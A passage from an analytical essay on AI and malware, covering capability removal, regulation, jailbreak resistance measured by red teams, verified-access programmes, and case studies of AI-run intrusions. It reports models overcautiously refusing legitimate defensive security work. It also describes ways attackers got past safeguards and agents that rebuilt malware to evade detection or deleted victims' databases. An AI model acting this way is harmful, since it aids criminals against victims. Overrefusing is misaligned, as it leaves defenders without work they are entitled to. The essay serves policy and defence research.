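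The account script meets none of these conditions. Companies can limit what each account may do and log who does what, the script alone does little damage, and its text contains nothing that a restriction could target. The exploit-writing ability of Mythos Preview comes much closer to meeting them. The potential harm was large, defenders could not patch thousands of vulnerabilities at once, and Anthropic could choose who received the model.

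### Removing or withholding a capability

Anderljung and Hazell also think that some capabilities should not exist. Their example is DeepNude, an application that digitally removed clothes from pictures of people. It had hardly any legitimate use, so destroying its value would have been a benefit of banning it. For general models, they suggest changing the training data to make harmful tasks harder. OpenAI, for example, filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator, DALL-E 2.

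Removing a harmful ability from a model works if it can be separated from the useful ones, as it largely can for an image generator. But Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general progress in programming and reasoning, and removing the knowledge behind it would probably also make the model worse at finding and repairing faults. Filtering the training data might remove some specialised knowledge of malware, but it could hardly remove the knowledge needed to list accounts.

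Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort outside the model. They argue that the best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also want companies to judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing models and other technology. In 2024 they considered this risk low for open models used to find software vulnerabilities automatically. Marginal risk is still the right thing to measure, but that estimate is out of date now that Mythos Preview has found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

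They recommend testing models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead these tests, because a company that discovers its model can hack must admit to releasing an offensive tool, and might prefer not to find out. Anthropic found that its model could hack, published the results and restricted the release, so this incentive does not always stop companies from looking. But its decision also shows a weakness in relying on outside defences, which take time to build. Withholding a model can give defenders that time, even if it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

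In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. They disagree less than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it is useless to train models to refuse. For malware, O'Keefe's position seems right. A model can reasonably refuse when a user announces a plan to extort a dentist, but it has no basis for refusing to write the account script, and the company's own controls have to deal with the intruder.

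### Broad rules and shallow rules

Lawmakers face the same problem when they write one rule for a model with thousands of uses. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that such rules are often "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants all help make decisions about people, so lawmakers can require fairness and explanations from all of them. A general-purpose model, however, might write a children's story that is unsuitable for children, a contract that contains invented facts or a computer program that is insecure. These uses often share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it, which are poor guides to harm.

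The criticism applies to rules based on computing power. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after the first stage often brings out hidden abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of computing power can have very different abilities. Companies can also adapt to a technical rule. Wang and colleagues describe how European law on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which alter a plant's genes at random and may be no safer.

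A threshold can be useful without predicting harm. It can identify the few companies that must examine their models closely, leaving the actual assessment to those examinations. Wang and colleagues accept that thresholds are easy to verify, but they doubt the examinations too, because testing a model by itself leaves out the people and organisations who will use it. This objection only partly applies to cybersecurity. Anthropic's Firefox experiment measured a definite ability, and the model's skill at security led the company to restrict the release. The experiment could not measure how many criminals would want to use the model or how well their victims would be protected.

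The criticism is weaker still against a rule that names a particular harm. Wang and colleagues would allow technical rules when rules about conduct are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the costs. They suggest that lawmakers might require image generators to block intimate images of real people. The EU's new ban on systems that generate such images without consent is similar, and it is not shallow even though it applies to many products. Their criticism therefore holds for rules that treat all general-purpose models alike, but much less for rules about one harmful output.

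Malware fits these conditions less well, because the law already prohibits breaking into computers and a technical rule could also stop legitimate work. A rule requiring models to refuse scripts that list network accounts, for example, would be specific and easy to test, but most of the people it stopped would be administrators. Lawmakers could instead require "appropriate measures against malware", which would allow administrators to get their scripts but would leave unclear what providers must do about intruders.

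## Safeguards, circumvention and verified access

Whether a provider's measures against malware are "appropriate" depends partly on how well any such measures work. Government testers have measured how long an expert needs to defeat the safeguards of leading models, and security researchers have read the prompts attackers typed. Safeguards fail in several ways, only some of which involve circumvention.

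### What counts as circumvention

Circumvention means getting help from a model by defeating a safeguard that its provider meant to withhold that help. When users do this through their prompts, security researchers call it a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, defines jailbreaks as "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance".

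An intruder can ask a model for a script that lists every account on a network and get it without circumventing anything, because no safeguard engages. The provider has good reason to allow that request, but in other cases it has left a gap. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, describes such gaps, in which models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

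A criminal can also use forged certificates to gain access to features that a provider reserves for security professionals. A thief who logs in with a verified user's password doesn't need to forge anything, because the account's owner has already passed the check.

Although these cases can overlap, for instance when a user lies to the model itself, they are worth separating because the remedies differ. A provider can retrain a model against jailbreaks or extend a filter to cover a gap, but neither measure would have stopped the forger or the thief. A news story about a criminal who "got round" a chatbot's safeguards could be about any of the four.

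### Logs from attackers' computers

Programming assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave a log of prompts on the user's own computer. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected many of these logs from machines that attackers had used. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, sorts the activity into three kinds. Some attackers used AI to write malicious code, which was occasionally very sophisticated. Others used it to run criminal campaigns on a larger scale. Many used it to search for vulnerabilities, including for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reporting flaws.

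Safeguards gave little protection on any of the platforms. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without a sophisticated technique, and refusals achieved little. One attacker switched from a model that refused to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Another ran denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. A model eventually objected to this attacker's requests, but only after the tools had been built.

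The attackers' results depended heavily on their skill. Beginners got malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and they couldn't improve or update them. Experienced attackers pushed the models to produce complex software.

Talos could read these logs only because their owners had been careless. A careful attacker deletes the logs or works on a machine that researchers never see, so the findings may not hold for the most capable groups. The collection probably also leaves out people who gave up after a refusal, because they never became attackers and Talos had no reason to examine their computers. It therefore cannot show how often safeguards succeed. Providers' records, such as those behind a study of 832 banned accounts, cover customers who hide their logs, but not those whose misuse the provider never noticed.

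Much vulnerability research is also legitimate. A model that helped a bug hunter may have done what its provider wanted, and Biasini identifies supporting such work without helping criminals as the central problem for safeguards. Even so, the attackers' carelessness makes the main finding more worrying, because people who failed to cover their own tracks still got what they wanted, most of them without much effort.

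### What it costs to defeat a safeguard

AISI measures safeguards by the time an expert needs to defeat them. Its red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, looks for universal jailbreaks. These work across a range of malicious requests and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. By December 2025 the team had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

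However, safeguards had become much harder to defeat in one area, biological misuse. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with such misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

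Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, reports that one model resisted biology-related requests for about five hours and other harmful requests for about ten minutes. One reason is that companies have built extra filters for biology. AISI also suggests that misuse is easier to defend against when few harmless requests resemble it. That would make malware harder to defend against, because so much ordinary programming resembles it.

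How well a model resists attack depends more on how much work the company has put into its defences than on how capable the model is. Using data from a public competition, AISI found that general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance between models.

Some companies have since put more work into cybersecurity. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, says AISI's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what appears to be the same exercise, in which the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was working as an agent over several turns. Six hours is a great improvement on ten minutes,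 but the figures come from different tests, and the earlier test was not specifically about hacking.

Six hours of expert work would hardly deter a government's hackers, but it could deter a petty criminal unless someone else has already done the work and published the result, as happened with the ten-minute attack. How quickly companies repair a safeguard therefore matters as much as how strong it was originally. AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies so that they can fix them.

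### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again, and OpenAI allows for this in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Automated attackers converse with the model and adjust their approach as they go. If an attacker has n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Astra did better on this test than OpenAI's earlier models.

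This is a demanding standard. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is set at 1 percent for illustration, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. If the provider notices and closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to just under 10 percent. Account monitoring can therefore make trained refusal more effective even if the model gets no better at judging any single request. The formula underestimates the attacker's chances in one respect, because real attackers learn from their failures.

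OpenAI has connected the two layers more directly. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra was trained so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI's jailbreak tests leave out the filters that surround the model in ordinary use, so an attacker would face more obstacles than the tests include.

Attackers refused by one model can also turn to another with weaker safeguards. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for them, on 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The two best closed models, whose weights the provider does not release, gave prohibited answers less than 1 percent of the time, and all the closed frontier models did so less than 16 percent of the time.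 The leading open-weight model did so 44 percent of the time.

AISI nevertheless sees a use for strong safeguards on the most capable models. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the period after defenders learn of a dangerous capability and before attackers can use it in practice. Defenders can repair software during this period, but the buffer will not last, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly.

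### Why most alarms can be false

A provider that made its filters stricter would also block more legitimate requests. Oathout and colleagues point out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter can flag more legitimate requests than malicious ones.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider receives 1,000,000 security-related requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones would flag 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. Only about 9 percent of the flagged requests would be malicious.

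The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (m × c) ÷ (m × c + (1 − m) × w)

where m is the malicious share of all requests, c is the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and w is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. In the example this gives

(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

Catching more malicious requests barely improves the accuracy of the flags. If the filter caught 99 percent of malicious requests instead of 95, its flags would still be right only 9 percent of the time. Reducing false flags helps much more. With w at 0.1 percent, the filter wrongly flags 999 legitimate requests instead of 9,990, and about 49 percent of its flags are right, though 50 malicious requests still get through.

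The provider could send every flagged request to a second check. If this check is as accurate as the original filter, and its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, it confirms about 900 of the malicious requests and only 100 of the legitimate ones. Ninety percent of the confirmed flags are right, but almost twice as many malicious requests get through as with the filter alone. In practice the mistakes would often coincide, because if one program flags a request, another probably will too.

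The effect of a false flag depends on what the provider does with it. Users may never notice a flag that only prompts a closer look. If the provider blocks the answer, a 1 percent false-positive rate is a minor annoyance to someone who asks one security question a month, but a professional who sends 100 legitimate requests a day can expect to be blocked about once a day.

### The defenders who get refused

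In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests from people defending computer systems. They used 2,390 such requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. They refused 43.8 percent of those about hardening systems against attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

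Wording had a large effect on refusals. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the rest. They refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they had permission or were on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of those without such a statement. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate these statements with attackers, who make them too. That is understandable, but it leaves honest defenders with no way to prove their role or permission in the conversation.

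The models in the study date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the rates may be too high for current models. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor and handles harmful ones more safely.

Refusals still obstructed security work in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* recounts that Hugging Face's main cloud-based model refused to do forensic work on the break-in. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response. Hugging Face could switch at short notice because hosting such models is its business, but a hospital or a town council probably could not have done the same.

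Delays like this can waste one of the defenders' main advantages. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can't help with that*, observes that an intruder must avoid detection at every step, while a defender needs to notice only once. But noticing helps little if the investigation then stops. The risk is greater when a security team hands the investigation to an AI agent, which may not be able to rephrase a request or do the work by hand. Bianco accepts safeguards but wants each organisation to set its own and be able to lift some temporarily under authorised circumstances.

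Luta Security, a consultancy, goes further, arguing that the danger lies in software flaws rather than in the models that find them, and that defenders should get broad access as fast as possible. This argument is less convincing given the backlog of unpatched flaws found by Mythos Preview, which suggests that defenders cannot repair flaws as quickly as models find them. A provider also cannot let customers choose their own safeguards without first knowing who they are, because some of them are criminals.

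### Checking the person instead of the request

Verified access means giving sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and work the provider has checked. Anthropic first did this under Project Glasswing, when it gave Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen, for defensive work, and later added about 150 more, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. The company said it wanted to release models this capable generally, but that no one in the industry had yet developed robust safeguards against misuse. It also expected similar models to become more common within six to twelve months.

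Security professionals can now apply for access themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in the version of October 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only | 75 |
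| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | 25 |

All three include recent Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid account can apply for the kind of model that only selected organisations could use in April. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

That researcher must describe the work and provide a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of real security work. A testing firm can show, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm that lacks these must have at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and a document such as a client reference. Companies that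 test their own systems must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance, which is the information missing from the request for the account script.

In every access tier, including those for verified users, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Cycode, a security company that joined an earlier version of the programme, reported that Anthropic blocked ransomware development for all users. The model or a filter may also block work that an approved user's tier allows.

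OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for a whole team, and those who prove more about their defensive work can request higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers and planned to give defenders access later through a scheme called Daybreak Blue, according to its *Path to Astra*. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, says the wider Daybreak programme offers a less restricted Astra to vetted defence organisations, researchers and people who maintain infrastructure. They can use it to confirm vulnerabilities, analyse malware and develop ways to detect attacks.

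Verified access also reduces false alarms from filtering. In the invented example, suppose that 80 percent of the legitimate requests come from verified users and the provider stops filtering those requests. The same filter, with its 1 percent error rate, then wrongly flags 1,998 requests instead of 9,990, and about a third of its flags are correct instead of a tenth or less. The calculation assumes that no criminal gets verified. That will sometimes be false, so it is sensible that the real programmes relax their safeguards for verified users rather than remove them.

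### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Verification requires security workers to give up some privacy. They must provide identity documents, and Anthropic by default retains data from everyone in its programme to watch for misuse. A security team's requests may describe unfixed weaknesses in its employer's defences, so the records would be valuable to an attacker who obtained them. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention and plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage that they control, but individual researchers have less bargaining power to secure such terms.

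The programmes also exclude some legitimate users. Anthropic's is closed to people on its free plan, and individuals cannot get Red Team Access. Organisations that qualify may have to wait, since the target for Red Team decisions is two weeks and high demand has slowed reviews. A security company needs separate approval to use the programme on behalf of clients, and it cannot yet offer them a product that lets them prompt the model themselves. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the limits are hindering network defenders as well as researchers who work on attacks.

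Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Joint review is understandable for tools that could disable a power grid, but a European grid operator might be uneasy about needing US government cooperation to test its own equipment. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Criminals have more reason to steal a verified account than an ordinary one, so both companies have tightened their login rules. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key, in this case kept on a physical device, so a thief cannot trick the owner into typing it on a fake website.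 Members who do not comply keep their ChatGPT accounts but lose the extra access.

Anthropic's rules also cover API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model without a person logging in. Organisations with Defense Access must currently replace these keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the programme will no longer allow long-lived keys in that tier. Red Team applicants must attest that they use company-controlled devices and carry out background checks. Theft of ordinary accounts and keys remains a separate problem because these rules don't apply to most customers.

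An identity check establishes who a person is and perhaps what job they do, but it cannot prevent a verified professional from later using an exploit to commit a crime. It does make misuse easier to trace, since the provider has a name and usually a record of the requests. That should be a stronger deterrent to a penetration tester with a career to lose than to an anonymous criminal overseas, who is unlikely to apply under his own name.

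### Delaying a release

A provider that does not trust its filters can also keep a model off the market. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters meant to detect harmful use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had delayed some launches.

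Companies have little reason to exaggerate the weakness of their own products, so the admission is good evidence that the filters were inadequate. It also fits the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developers build and how they test them. But Anthropic sets the standard and decides when its filters have met it, and the pause applies only to new models.

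In June 2026 the United States imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. OODA Loop attributed the restrictions partly to a report claiming that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic's November pause was voluntary and does not bind competitors. OpenAI had released Astra to the public in September, although the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI relied on stronger safeguards and on limits to access to the most advanced functions instead of holding the whole model back. A pause at one company gives defenders extra time only against abilities that attackers cannot already get from another company.

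## How much AI adds to malicious software in practice

Refusing a request or delaying a model's release hinders criminals only if the model would have given them something they lacked. The extra speed, scale or ability a person gains from AI is usually called uplift. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it.

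### Using AI and gaining from it

Anthropic looks at uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. Suppose a criminal who extorts money from dentists' offices starts using a model. The criminal gains speed if a new piece of ransomware takes two days to write instead of ten, and scale if they can handle fifteen victims a month instead of three. They gain depth if they can get further in an attack, for example by reaching the backup server when they had never got past the receptionist's computer before. A skilled programmer may gain a lot of speed and no depth, whereas a beginner may become able to do something they couldn't do before.

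Investigators usually can't measure these gains because they know what a criminal did with AI but not what the same criminal would have done without it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for it, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. The uplift is the difference between 17 and the number that the same person would have attacked in that month without Claude. Claude made little difference if that number was 15, but did work that would otherwise have taken a group of criminals if it was 1. The records of what the criminal typed are consistent with either number.

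Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that most cybercrime today relies on ready-made programs, scripts and templates that circulate online. Somebody who asks a model for ransomware could often have bought or copied some instead, so the fair comparison is between the model's ransomware and what was already available.

Writing the program is also only part of the crime. If a model helps with a share f of the work and makes that share s times faster, then

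time with AI ÷ time without AI = (1 − f) + f ÷ s

Hughes and colleagues consider coding a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime, where success depends more on administration, logistics and managing customers. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that writing malware takes up 10 percent of an extortionist's time and a model makes it ten times faster. The whole crime then takes 91 percent as long as before (0.9 + 0.01). If an AI agent instead makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster, the crime takes 28 percent as long (0.2 + 0.08). A model that programs only moderately well but can run the whole operation might therefore add much more to crime than one that only writes excellent malware.

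The clearest way to measure AI's contribution would be an experiment in which some attackers have a model and others do not. Researchers can hardly run this on real criminals, and Hughes and colleagues warn that what experienced researchers achieve in a well-funded laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals adopt. Comparing periods before and after a model's release is easier but less informative. One study that Hughes and colleagues cite found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release, but many other things changed over the same period. Most of the remaining evidence comes from companies that observe misuse and from what criminals write to each other.

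### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. For each account, the company summarised what the person had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

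Developing malware was the most common use, involving 560 of the accounts, or 67 percent. This broad category includes tools for managing accounts automatically as well as code that most people would recognise as malicious. About 65 percent of the people used the model to disguise files or information, and 56 percent to collect data from a computer. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to help them move from one machine to another on a victim's network.

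So most of these people wanted help preparing an attack. The balance shifted slightly during the year. Between the first and second halves, developing tools of this kind became 12 percent less frequent, while listing the accounts on a system, which an attacker probably does after getting in, became 8.9 percent more frequent.

The most widely quoted finding concerns risk. In the first half of the period, Anthropic rated about 33 percent of the accounts as medium risk or higher, and in the second half about 56 percent. The ratings come from a score that the company devised, which runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts: the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors:

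risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Anthropic adds its three parts instead:

score = threat profile + model's contribution + impact

The difference between adding and multiplying matters most when one part of the score is zero. Someone who writes working ransomware but loses their account before using it has had no observed impact. Multiplying the parts can then give a score of zero, even though this is the sort of person a provider wants to notice early. Adding them still counts the other two parts. Suppose, using invented points, that this person gets 30 for threat profile, 25 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. The total is 55, well above the study's average of 46.8.

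The score therefore measures how much attention an account deserves, and Guru and colleagues state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It does not measure uplift either, because only one of its three parts concerns what the model contributed. An account can also score highly because its owner is dangerous or the target is valuable. A rise from 33 to 56 percent means Anthropic found a larger share of the accounts worrying. It does not mean that attacks became 1.7 times as successful, or even that there were more attackers, since a share can rise while the total falls.

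The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because the company had enough detail to identify their techniques. People who tried something once and gave up would have left less to analyse, so the sample probably makes the typical misuser seem more active than they are. The sample covers only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic designed the score and calculated it partly from its own safety filters.

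Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk people misuse a model in each half of a year. In the first half, the provider catches and bans 20 percent of the low-risk people and 10 percent of the higher-risk people, so 100 of the 300 banned accounts, or a third, are higher-risk. In the second half, it catches 25 percent of the higher-risk people and the same share of the low-risk people as before. Now 250 of the 450 banned accounts, or 56 percent, are higher-risk, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

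That would be a large improvement in detection, and Anthropic did see more requests for help inside networks, so the rise may well be partly real. But a better detector would also find more of these requests. The company has since adjusted its detection to find more of the highest-risk accounts, which is sensible for safety but will make any future rise harder to interpret.

The study also claims that technical skill matters little. After the researchers removed skill from the score, skill correlated with the remainder at only 0.28, accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. They conclude that the people who get the most uplift are not necessarily the more skilled. This seems to conflict with Talos's finding that attackers' results depended heavily on skill. One explanation is that Talos looked at how well the programs worked, while Anthropic's score depends partly on what people asked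 for, and a beginner can ask for the same thing as an expert but get a much worse result.

### Five attacks

In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation that the security company Bitdefender published in November 2026, Baciu distinguishes three kinds of attack. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware. In an AI-assisted one, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, the AI runs the break-in itself, choosing commands and adjusting them to the results.

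The ransomware in Anthropic's August 2025 report was AI-generated and sold by somebody in Britain who had been active on criminal forums since at least January of that year. Packages were priced between 400 and 1,200 dollars. Claude supplied the difficult parts of the code, including the encryption and the features for avoiding detection. The seller directed the work, set the prices, posted advertisements with video demonstrations and described the goods as "for educational and research use only".

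Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or repaired the complex parts without AI. If so, this is the clearest gain in ability among the five cases, because without a model the seller would have had no ransomware of their own to sell, though they might have resold someone else's. The company gave no figures for sales or victims, so the harm is much less well documented than the gain in ability. It also banned the account, which would be a much bigger problem for a seller who could not fix the product alone than for a good programmer, at least until the seller found another model.

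In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an AI-operated espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to Guru and colleagues, the model moved between stages of the attack, choosing what to do and which data to collect. People had built the software that let the model do this and connected it to freely available security testing tools.

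The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. Unlike those accounts, it had the model string the techniques together with little human help. Hughes and colleagues, however, think the group automated common tools to increase scale, without technical innovation, and they cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. Both descriptions can be true. It is unknown how many people the group would have needed to do the same work by hand, and a state-sponsored group may well have had them.

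Anthropic's September 2026 report covers another espionage group, GTG-20006. One of its operators is a Russian speaker, and Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

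AI helped at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It was most important for maintaining the group's malware. AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until it went undetected. People mainly refined the instructions behind these automated processes, though they also directed some of the break-ins.

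This is the best evidence of speed in the five cases, because there is a known baseline. Espionage groups have always had to replace their tools once defenders learned to detect them, and detection was worthwhile partly because replacing the tools took time and money. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden back onto defenders, but adds "at least in theory". The group did not necessarily gain much depth, because if it really is Midnight Blizzard, it could carry out sophisticated espionage long before it used AI.

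In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported a fourth case, which it considered the first documented ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. According to Clark (2026), the attacker, which Sysdig named JADEPUFFER, entered one server through a known weakness and then moved to another that held a business's production database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note.

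Several signs pointed to a model. The attacker's code contained long explanations of its own purpose, which people seldom write for commands they will use once. The attacker also recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds with a fix that matched the cause, and acted on ordinary written text found on the target. However, "from start to finish" does not include the preparation. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports Clark's clarification that a person set up the infrastructure, obtained the first credentials and chose the victim.

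The attack was poorly designed for extortion. The software created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from technical documentation, but it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years. Clark cannot tell whether the model copied the address from its training data or the criminal controls it. According to a comment in the code, the attacker had already copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

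The victim still loses the data despite this kind of incompetence, but it suggests that the operator either didn't check the model's work or didn't know what to check. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, Sysdig reported on 20 July that the attacker had re-entered the same server and placed a new program there to attack trained AI models and related files of roughly 180 types. Somebody was evidently still working on the operation, though it is unclear from this whether a person or a model wrote the new program.

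The Bitdefender case combined human and AI work. An affiliate of 3AM, a ransomware group, broke into a school in Britain and then reached others connected with it. When a command failed, the next attempt came after 40 to 101 seconds, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu infers from this timing that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries.

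Apart from the ransomware, the attacker mostly used tools already on the schools' computers, plus a few publicly available ones. So if AI contributed, it probably helped with spreading through the network, not with writing the malware. Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, so it does not know which model was involved, where it ran, or whether a person was simply copying commands and error messages back and forth. The account of the AI's role is based on nine retries, and Baciu calls it an interpretation.

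### The case for scepticism

These cases offer sceptics considerable support. Clark describes none of JADEPUFFER's techniques as novel or sophisticated, and Baciu found nothing new in the tools used against the schools. An earlier Bitdefender analysis of about 700,000 security incidents found that 84 percent of the serious attacks abused legitimate tools already on the victim's machines. An attacker who uses AI to do what attackers already did has not obviously gained anything.

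This is a strong reply to claims that AI makes attacks more sophisticated, but a weaker one to claims that it makes them more widespread. Many organisations never repair known weaknesses, so familiar attacks still work on them. If an agent can try every old method against every neglected server with little effort, the number of victims can rise without anyone inventing anything. Clark expects this to happen, but JADEPUFFER is only one operation and isn't enough to establish that it has.

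The poor quality of the results is another reason for doubt. The security company ZeroFox considers the code that autonomous agents currently produce unreliable and likely to lead to broken extortion demands. In the first half of 2026, it had seen a surge in altered chatbots for criminals and in stolen AI credentials, but it had not seen anyone selling a packaged tool for attacks run by agents. Criminals usually sell what works, so the absence of such a tool is some evidence that these attacks don't yet work well, though that evidence can go out of date in a month.

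Sceptics also question the sources of the evidence. Sysdig, Bitdefender and ZeroFox sell protection against attacks like those they describe. Hughes and colleagues note that security firms have clear incentives to present small experiments by criminals as a major phenomenon, and that AI companies and security vendors generally do not publish the data behind their reports. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, since a report that criminals use its product is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the product is. Its cases are also not typical, as the company describes them as the most notable and novel it found. All the malicious hacking among them involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable or Mythos.

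The reports may still be accurate. Sysdig published the attacker's code, which other specialists can examine, and Clark admitted that a person chose the victim, which weakened the company's own headline. But the companies choose which attacks to publicize, and they are unlikely to issue a press release about an attack in which AI made no difference.

### Evidence from criminal forums

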